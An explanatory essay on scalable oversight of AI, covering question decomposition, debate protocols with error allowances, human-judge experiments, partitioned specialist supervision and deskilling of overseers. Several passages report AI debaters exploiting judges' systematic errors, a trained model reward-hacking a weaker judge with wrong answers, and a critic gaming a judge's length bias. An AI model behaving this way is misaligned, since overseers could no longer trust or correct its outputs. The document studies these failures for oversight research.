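Christiano accepted this loss and proposed splitting tasks anyway, which would leave an "impoverished overseer" able to answer only about a billion common questions. A group of such overseers would translate badly by itself, but it might learn to make good use of outside help, including human translators. He also thought that some skills that seem to require seeing the whole could survive the split. He had played a few rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows, backing each claim with a simpler one, until the judge has to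 look at only a single pixel. He thought the honest player could win quite easily.

Dai replied that the loss would also affect the skills that make an overseer safe. Understanding a request requires noticing when it is ambiguous, which people with a shallow grasp of a language often fail to do. Being helpful requires sensing what the other person would object to. If people can't explain these skills either, overseers who see only fragments will take requests too literally. Outside advice brings back the original problem, because large pieces might contain an attack and small ones leave out too much.

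In the discussion that followed, Christiano agreed that a small set of simple questions could not reliably detect ambiguities, but he distinguished misunderstanding someone from working against them. In Dai's example, an AI system told to make money hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he thought a system could probably avoid and its user could correct. This is reasonable if the user finds out in time, but less reassuring for an overseer whose mistakes may never be discovered.

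If an overseer sees only inputs from a finite list, someone could record her response to each one and replace her with that lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookups could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Christiano accepted this. He argued that if people can reason their way to anything by taking enough small steps, then some such table must be enough, and that finding a small one would be a major advance. But whoever wrote the table would have to spell out how to reason, which is very different from relying on a person's good sense.

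Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, doubted that the members' good intentions would carry over to the group. He called the scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room may produce excellent Chinese, but the person inside has no influence over what the replies say. Similarly, if each member of a group works for one day and sees one fragment, nobody can tell whether the group is doing good or harm.

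Yudkowsky also asked how a group like this could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that has no everyday analogy. He imagined members who know only arithmetic in the morning and have learned some algebra by evening. He could not see how they could invent the method except by running a program that none of them understood.

Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real, and gave an example of how a group of well-meaning people could go wrong. One person answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "Which action is best by those values?" Each question is harmless alone, but together they lead the group to pursue a rough guess about the user's values as if it were exact. Christiano hoped to find rules for splitting questions that avoid such combinations. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether people can split up difficult thinking at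 all, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano also offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois, one of the winners, argued that a system can be open to attack even if every member is safe. A group that passes enough notes around can probably carry out any computation, so some input could make it run a harmful one even though each person does only a harmless step. Hackers already do something similar when they chain together fragments of a program's own code. Saunders added that limiting what each person sees may make such an input harder to notice, so the group could lose some of the security that its members gain.

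Another objection is the amount of work required. Splitting a question into 16 pieces at each of three levels produces 4,096 small questions, which would take 68 hours to answer at one minute each. Christiano planned to train an AI model to imitate the group's answers quickly, then build the next group from copies of that model. Even so, some researchers doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could produce AI systems about as capable as those trained by other methods. If they can't, companies will be tempted to use the other methods.

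### A refund in five pieces

Suppose an agent at the payments company writes a new refund feature, and the company splits the review among five people, each of whom sees only one piece.

| What the reviewer sees | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Does it refund the right amount? | Yes |
| The message to the bank | Does the refund function attach a new reference number each time it runs? | Yes |
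| The retry rule | If the bank hasn't replied within 30 seconds, does the refund function run again? | Yes |
| The bank's instructions | Does the bank ignore a second message with the same reference number? | Yes |
| The permission check | Can only support staff issue refunds? | Yes |

All five answers are correct, and each piece looks sensible. But if the bank pays a refund and its reply gets lost, the refund function runs again after 30 seconds and attaches a new reference number. The bank then treats the second request as a new refund and pays the customer twice.

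The engineer might well have caught this flaw if she had seen the whole change, since she knows that a payment message may arrive twice. None of the five reviewers had a reason to think of it. The company could add a sixth question, asking whether a retry keeps the original reference number, but whoever writes that question must already have noticed how the pieces interact. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because sixteen pieces form 120 pairs and 560 groups of three, and this flaw involves three.

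Splitting also changes which questions people face. Researchers call the questions that an oversight method puts to people its induced distribution, and the questions people normally meet the natural distribution. The engineer's hit rate comes from whole changes, so the company can't assume that it applies to fragments. The company would have to test reviewers on fragments, and test the whole procedure on planted flaws that span several fragments.

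The company could run the small checks first and then give the engineer the entire change along with the results. It could also test the feature against a simulated bank that pays but never replies. That test would reveal the double refund immediately, but someone would still have to think of testing for a lost reply.

A milder kind of splitting does seem to help software reviewers a little. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers to review changes to a small Pac-Man-style game. Half received a code clean-up and a new feature mixed together, and half received them as two separate changes. Those with separate changes raised fewer false alarms but did not find more defects. Unlike the five refund reviewers, the developers were free to look beyond the changes they were given, and those with separate changes looked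 at more of the surrounding code.

### Experiments with human judges

In an early test, the research organisation Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review made a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert supplied quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and at least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if every step looked valid.

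Ought analysed 49 arguments. The best settings it reported gave 69% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. With those settings, the procedure accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the results, and other reasonable choices gave 59% or 55% accuracy. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

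Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for its characters. The characters were immature adults, which was clear from the full review but not from any short quotation. Under another setting, the procedure accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing, which is hard to do when someone else has chosen what to show.

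In more recent experiments, an AI model does the splitting. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine subtasks, answer them and rate its confidence in each answer. It passed the subtasks it rated below 80%, about a fifth of the total, to a person, then combined all the answers. The researchers tried this on questions where the model was least confident.

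| Share of answers correct | People alone | With splitting | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding (FACTS Search) | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8% | 33% |

The fact-finding result is the most encouraging because people contributed to it. Many of these questions chain several facts together, and a person can look up each one separately. On the stories, the model passed only 0.5% of subtasks to people, and the final score matched the model's own. The improvement on the stories shows that the model read long stories better than hurried people did, so it isn't evidence of better oversight. The samples were also small. The 18% is two right answers out of eleven, and the 8% is one out of twelve.

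The science questions often required people to satisfy several expert constraints at once, which fits Dai's objection. On some of them, the model's confidence was at least 90% on every subtask and no one was asked for help, but the final answer was still wrong.

Splitting questions into subtasks did not improve accuracy on three sets of questions about deception. In some of these, people had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was acting suspiciously. The model that did the splitting broke up the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included a subtask on whether the AI was being deceptive. A person could have answered every subtask correctly without doing any oversight. The choice of subtasks therefore needs oversight too, especially when an AI system makes it.

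Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask relates to the overall aim. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to safety, and took the most common answer from three people on each question. When Gemini split the questions, accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for people without help.

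Overall accuracy rose slightly, but only because people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. On the questions Gemini got wrong, people were right 36.2% of the time without help but only 21.8% with it. Out of every 1,000 questions, they corrected about 80 of Gemini's errors instead of 132. Their accuracy at recognising detailed plans for unsafe actions also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%.

One likely reason is that people had little left to judge. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between groups doesn't establish that the assistance caused the difference. Still, a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that splitting the questions helped, when it may have removed many of the corrections that made human review worthwhile.

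These studies used non-experts and particular ways of splitting questions, so other methods may work better. But in mid-2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method had beaten judges who consulted a frontier model however they liked.

### Putting the answers back together

Even a good split leaves some pieces that require judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from safety research, where developers may study a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how relevant the experiment is to whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own aims. This question is much smaller than whether the new system is safe, but experts can still disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Existing methods rely on one person being able to answer each subquestion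 correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Answers given as probabilities are also hard to combine because they may share errors, as with the ten safety studies that all depended on one assumption. The hit rates of two code reviewers don't show whether they miss the same flaws, so the company would need to test both reviewers on the same set of flaws.

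In safety research, shared errors can come from the human reviewers' biases and the studies' methods as well as from the AI agents' training. Some of these links are hard to find, because pieces of evidence can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them are correlated. For example, knowing the result of one fair coin toss doesn't help us predict whether two tosses match, but knowing both results does. The links can also change. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't may become wrong at once.

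Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight are unsuitable for overall safety assessments. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue before a judge, breaking a claim into steps that follow logically from one another. A safety assessment, however, has to weigh many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence.

Designers can sometimes ask specialists to rule out a wrong answer instead of identifying the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* derives an unbiased estimate of an AI system's overall accuracy from the answers specialists rule out. Suppose each question has five options, and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. A wrong answer from the AI will match the ruled-out option a quarter of the time, so if 5% of the AI's answers match, about 20% are wrong. The designer still doesn't know which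 of the remaining answers are wrong, so this method can be used to measure a system's accuracy but not to approve a particular answer.

For safety assessments, Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping explicitly how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as some engineers already do in safety cases. They also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check thoroughly. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much the new studies had preserved. But high accuracy would show only that the new studies preserve the original conclusions, and if those conclusions all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the new studies could repeat it.

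## Designing oversight that tolerates some wrong judgments

People will misjudge some pieces of a question, however carefully someone splits it up. Designers can plan for this by accepting a conclusion only when it would still hold if some of those judgments were wrong.

A majority vote among several people removes most random mistakes but not shared ones, as with the ten safety studies. Mistakes that recur when someone repeats the question are systematic and much harder to design around.

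### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a person decides which one wins. Nobody could check every step of a thousand-page safety assessment, but an AI system attacking it can point to one faulty step, then to the faulty part of that step, and so on until the disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so that training both systems to win would make them honest.

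*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a question at all, the amount of the transcript a judge must inspect needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the length therefore adds only a small, fixed amount of reading. But because the judge inspects so little, a great deal depends on each judgment, and a mistake about the last disputed point may let the wrong side win the whole debate.

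### An allowance for unknown errors

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a form of debate that allows for such mistakes. He models a person as a function:

H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over Y. Given a question, H returns a probability for each answer, because the same person might answer differently on another day.

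Irving starts with a procedure that would ask people a huge number of questions and combine their answers. It would take far too long to run, so debate is used as a shortcut to its result, and is only as good as that result. Suppose the procedure would be safe if people made no mistakes, or only random ones, but they also make systematic errors on questions nobody has identified. Irving assumes that these errors are limited, with H wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, a distribution that describes how often each question comes up. Designers can deal with known weaknesses separately. For instance, the payments company could stop asking the engineer about encryption.

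In Irving's debate, one AI system defends a statement and the other challenges it. The challenger also chooses a rule, R, that marks some questions for rejection. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, the challenger may replace the person's answer with any other. The only limit is on how many questions it can mark:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Suppose the defender argues for a false statement, and its case relies on the engineer's mistakes. If she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, the challenger can mark exactly those and supply the correct answers, so the false statement loses. But the challenger can also overwrite correct answers, which makes some true statements lose. If both systems had unlimited computing power, the defender could win only when some argument for its statement was robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

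For example, suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger can mark 10,000 of them. If only 500 questions bear on a statement, the challenger can mark them all, and the statement loses even if it is true. If any one of 50,000 questions would be enough to establish the statement, at least 40,000 remain unmarked, and the defender can use one of those. The method therefore favours conclusions that people can reach in many different ways.

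The rule R has to cover every possible question, which is far too many to list. Irving's solution is to use a frozen copy of the challenger, which he calls Cliff:

1. The debate starts with a question, and someone saves a snapshot of the challenger at that point.
2. To find out whether a question is marked, someone asks Cliff, then resets it to the snapshot.
3. Someone draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
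4. The defender and challenger debate, and the challenger may overwrite the person's answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Resetting Cliff keeps its decisions consistent. Without the reset, the challenger could wait to see which answers were inconvenient and reject those. Checking the rejection rate takes no human judgment, so the check could be thorough. About 9,500 sample questions would be enough to measure a rate of around 1% to within 0.2 percentage points.

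However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, before the debate shows which questions matter. Irving considered having Cliff do this work gradually during the debate, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions, so he could not just give each branch its own share of the allowance. He left this problem unsolved. He was also not confident about what the method would guarantee with real debaters, whose computing power is limited.

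### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

The limit on errors means little until someone specifies the distribution μ. It could be the natural distribution or the induced distribution (the questions that trained debaters ask). Irving expects the two to be extremely different.

Suppose the engineer is wrong on 10,000 of the million questions, so in her ordinary work she is right 99% of the time. If the debaters learn to steer every debate towards those 10,000 questions, she will be wrong every time, even though she would still score 99% on an ordinary test.

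Letting the challenger overwrite some of the overseer's answers doesn't fully solve this. If the challenger may overwrite her answers to 1% of natural questions, that 1% could include every question the debaters ask. The challenger could then correct all her mistakes, but it could also overwrite all her correct answers, and her judgment would no longer decide anything. If the limit is instead 1% of the questions asked in debates, she may be wrong on all of them, and the challenger could then correct only 1% of her mistakes.

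The more the debaters concentrate their questions, the less her ordinary accuracy carries over to debates. If her error rate in ordinary work is ε, and no question is more than k times as common in debates as in ordinary work, her error rate in debates is at most kε. If ε is 1% and k is 5, the limit is 5%. In the example, each question she gets wrong has become 100 times as common, so the limit is 100% and her ordinary accuracy guarantees nothing.

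The company can record the questions the debaters ask, even if nobody knows the natural distribution. It can then test the engineer on a sample of them, provided someone can establish the correct answers. It would need to repeat the test after training the debaters further, because they may have learned to ask different questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, similarly requires people's input to reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

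### Measuring errors without an answer key

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Irving suggested two ways. A larger team with more time and expertise could sometimes produce more accurate answers, which would give some idea of how often the original answers were wrong. This method also requires knowing μ, which he said was hard. Developers could also raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

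Both suggestions have serious gaps. A team will overlook any mistake it shares with the original judge, so its estimate of ε may be too low. Tuning ε for usefulness shows how much error the debates can tolerate, but not how much error there is. If debates work only up to an ε of 2% and people are wrong on 4% of questions, the challenger can correct at most half of their mistakes.

Dai also offered an analogy in which a perfect oracle replaces the person. The oracle can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop running, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. Very few of all possible programs bear on that question, so the challenger could overwrite every relevant answer. The defender would then lose unless it could prove its claim without the oracle.

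Irving's reply discussed choosing ε but did not address the analogy. The analogy seems a serious objection when a safety question is unusual, because few other questions will bear on it. The company could use a narrower μ containing only questions about payment safety, which would leave the challenger fewer answers to overwrite, but someone would then have to measure the engineer's error rate on that set.

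Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a theory of human error needed to be much more detailed. A single ε doesn't show that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, or that manipulation can push those mistakes in a predictable direction.

### Philosophy outside the range of competence

Dai also worried that debates might raise kinds of questions people had never considered. A judge might give a confused answer or have to do philosophy, which Dai considers a general but very slow way for people to deal with unfamiliar problems.

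Irving replied that software can answer some of the questions in a debate. People who understand a subject fairly well can express part of it in formal rules and check those rules using judgments they make reliably, which leaves fewer questions to human judgment. The payments company might write a formal rule that one refund request must never cause two payments. A program could then check each new feature against the rule.

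Dai doubted that this would work for philosophy, because nobody can quickly become confident that a formal theory is right. He cited decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, which both looked promising but turned out to have flaws. Irving thought both were still useful within limits, like Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well for many purposes. Dai answered that nobody can say exactly where the philosophical theories work. An AI system that relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question could fail disastrously, especially if an adversary was looking for its mistakes.

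Irving responded that people can often recognise the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Problems with Newtonian physics appeared long before relativity and quantum mechanics. People could similarly conclude from a debate that existing theories don't settle a question, and then avoid relying on an answer. This would limit what they could use AI for, even if AI systems had already discovered the better theory. Irving accepted that the limit would be a serious problem if people could not succeed without that theory, for instance because several AI systems were competing.

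Dai thought decision theory was much more confused than this comparison implied. The comparison does seem to fit physics better than philosophy. Physicists can list the speeds, sizes and energies at which they have tested a theory, but it is much less clear how to tell whether a new moral problem resembles the ones a moral theory handles well. Declining to answer would still be safer than guessing, if people noticed they had reached the limit.

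### Arguments that survive a wrong step

Some researchers instead limit how much a conclusion can depend on any one step. An argument that needs all 99 of its steps fails if one is wrong, while a majority vote among 99 pieces of evidence can still be right despite many mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a form of debate that needs this kind of stability. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues turned this requirement into a simple rule under which the defender loses if its argument is too sensitive to small errors.

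Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing an error. If the defender says that only 50 support it, a single error could reverse the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, the challenger can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses.

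Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. The challenger gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. In any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

ρ = minimum of (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q)

With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

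The challenger picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance of picking those with more weight. If the conclusion is false, the chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. The defender then breaks that sub-claim down, and after d rounds a person judges the statement that remains. If the conclusion is false, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the person will be given a false statement in at least one of every 64 debates, on average. Running 191 debates would expose the false conclusion with about 95% probability, whereas checking every statement would mean checking 99³, or 970,299.

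But the proof assumes that the person's final answers are correct. Suppose the engineer is wrong on a random 1% of them. Over 191 debates, a defender with a true conclusion would lose about twice, and one with a false conclusion might lose only about five times. The company could no longer reject a conclusion after a single loss, and would need many more debates to tell true conclusions from false ones. If her mistakes were systematic and the defender could find them, even more debates might not help.

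*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) allows for human mistakes more directly. It requires the final result to stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers behind it are wrong. A single AI system can then prove its result to a checker who verifies only some of those answers, without a second system arguing against it. The paper suggests that designers could make many tasks this robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. But errors must be rare among the questions the method actually uses, so a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough.

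### Debate with human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after hearing from one human consultant. Debate had no clear advantage when AI systems filled those roles, with judges right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy.

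Newer AI debaters seem to help more. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

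| Share of judgments correct | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate also made judges less likely to abandon a correct answer. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views did so in 8.6% of debates but 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

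Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial AI models on their questions, and the models were right about 85–93% of the time before seeing any debate. The human judges were right only 57.6% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting any one model's answers. This fits the earlier finding by Recchia and colleagues that showing people arguments for both answers did not make them more accurate than deferring to the AI.

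Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question after the debate did not help; 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Highly confident judges were right more often. Of all the judges who saw debates, including those who later discussed them, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. This confident group made up only 27.6% of the total.

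When judges share an error, the wrong answer can win the vote, as experiments with panels of AI judges showed. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels that combined different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the correct one 27.8% of the time. The human experiments didn't make the same comparison, but these results are a reason to choose human judges with different backgrounds.

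None of this shows how people would cope with debaters trained to exploit their mistakes. The debaters in Carro's experiment argued for fixed claims, so the experiment measured average performance rather than the worst case that Irving's allowance is meant to cover.

The best evidence on training comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

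But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain itself. Human judges may have different biases, but a company could look for them by testing its judges on transcripts from trained debaters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also recommends checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before using debate on new kinds of question.

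### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Debate still requires someone who can judge the final point. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes a less demanding method, in which each specialist only has to say whether the answer lies in their own field. As the earlier five-option example showed, this can reveal how often an AI system is right even if nobody can answer the whole question.

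Suppose the payments company has an agent that works out which of ten components caused each failed payment. No single engineer understands all ten. For each failure, the company picks a component at random and asks its owner whether that component caused the failure. If the owner says yes, the company has the correct answer. If the owner says no, the company has ruled out one of the nine wrong answers, each of which was equally likely to be picked.

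Let A be the agent's accuracy, K the number of options, and r the share of ruled-out answers that match the agent's choice. When the agent is right, its choice never matches the ruled-out component. When it is wrong, it matches one time in K − 1. Therefore:

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

With ten components and a match rate of 3%, accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.03, or 73%. The paper's equivalent formula is (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where K is the number of components and q is the share that do not match. Here it gives 9 × 0.97 − 8 = 0.73.

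The random choice of component is essential because owners who volunteered answers might mostly rule out components that obviously had nothing to do with the failure. If half of the ruled-out components were ones the agent would never have named, the match rate would fall to 1.5%, and the company would estimate the agent's accuracy at 86.5% instead of 73%.

Ruled-out answers also contain much less information than correct ones. For n cases, the variances of the two estimates are:

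- **With correct answers:** A(1 − A) / n
- **With ruled-out answers:** (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n

With 300 correct answers, the estimate of 73% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. With 300 ruled-out answers, it would be about 8.9 points, so the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 90%. To match the precision of the correct answers, the company would need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out ones, which is about 12 times as many, or 3,600.

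The researchers tested the method on exams with known answers. They also combined the two kinds of answer, giving more weight to whichever estimate was more precise. The table shows averages over three runs, with the typical standard error of a single run in brackets.

| Estimated accuracy of the AI model | Sample of correct answers | Same number of ruled-out answers | Both kinds combined | Full answer key |
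|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.3% (2.4) | 77.0% (8.0) | 78.0% (1.8) | 78.0% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 92.9% (1.5) | 92.7% (2.7) | 91.9% (1.1) | 92.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 64.2% (4.4) | 59.2% (9.4) | 65.1% (3.3) | 59.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 47.6% (2.9) | 48.4% (7.7) | 44.9% (2.4) | 44.2% |

The samples contained 300 correct answers and 300 ruled-out answers, or 120 of each for GPQA. The combined estimates used more ruled-out answers, K − 1 for every correct one. These estimates were the most precise in all four tests, though not always the closest to the full answer key. The method can be very imprecise when there are many options. For example, on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the standard error using only ruled-out answers was more than 16 points.

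The researchers also used ruled-out answers to guide an automated search for better agent designs. The resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical abstracts, which suggests the method can help improve AI systems as well as measure them.

The ruled-out answers in these tests came from answer keys, not specialists, so the results confirm that the statistics work but don't show how accurate real specialists would be. Even rare mistakes would matter, because the formula multiplies the match rate by K − 1. Suppose 1% of the components that owners rule out are the cause of the failure. The agent will have correctly named 73% of those, which raises the match rate from 3% to 3.7% and lowers the estimate from 73% to about 67%. The company should therefore measure the owners' error rates too, by asking them about past failures whose causes it has already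 confirmed.

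## Keeping overseers in practice when the machine does the work

The methods so far assume that a company can measure an overseer's error rate and then rely on it. But when an AI system takes over the work, it changes what the overseer practises. The payments engineer learned to find flaws by writing payment code, watching it fail and repairing it, but now she reads code that the agents write.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they understand. The operator is left with whatever was too difficult to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. People find it very hard to keep watching a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires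 skill and a good picture of what the plant is doing, and operators get both from running it themselves. They also have to take over at the hardest time, when something unusual has gone wrong.

Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors won't. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

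The engineer loses practice in the same way. When 10% of the agents' 200 weekly changes were flawed, she saw about 1,000 flawed changes a year. At 2% she sees about 200, and at 0.2% she would see about 20. If the agents run their own tests first, the remaining flaws are also likely to be harder to spot.

### Not looking, forgetting and never learning

An overseer who misses a flaw may have stopped looking for it, forgotten how to find it, or never learned how. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

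| Problem | What has changed | How a test could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | She can find the flaw but checks too little | She does well when she knows it is a test, and worse in ordinary work |
| Deskilling | She has lost an ability she once had | She does worse than she used to, even without AI and when trying hard |
| Never-skilling | She never acquired the ability | She does worse than people who learned without AI |

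Researchers use the term complacency for checking a machine less than its reliability justifies. It often occurs together with automation bias. The two can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice when the advice is wrong.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

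| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, so the three groups would have scored nearly the same on a test with only good advice. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. They can't have lost their skill in a single session, so this looks like automation bias rather than deskilling.

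Software developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites research on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. They tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An engineer who does this may miss flaws she could easily have found, even if her skills haven't declined.

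### The colonoscopy dispute

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced an AI system with the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

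Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although a real loss of skill should probably have affected both.

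These objections vary in strength. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, so a simple shift towards younger patients can't explain it, but other differences might. The shortfall of 39 patients is about two per doctor, so a few doctors could account for much of it. The unchanged secondary results count against a broad loss of skill, but advanced growths are less common, so a real decline in finding them would be harder to detect.

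Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly when the machine was off, because they were used to it marking growths. Researchers could test this by asking the same doctors to search carefully through recorded examinations with known adenomas. If they scored as well as they had before the AI arrived, the problem would be attention or habit rather than deskilling.

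It is also unclear how much the AI helped. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which the same type of system did not improve detection. The Polish result is therefore a good reason to measure unaided performance, but weak evidence about how fast experts lose their skills.

### Which flying skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their skills at scanning instruments and flying by hand were mostly intact, although many said they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures.

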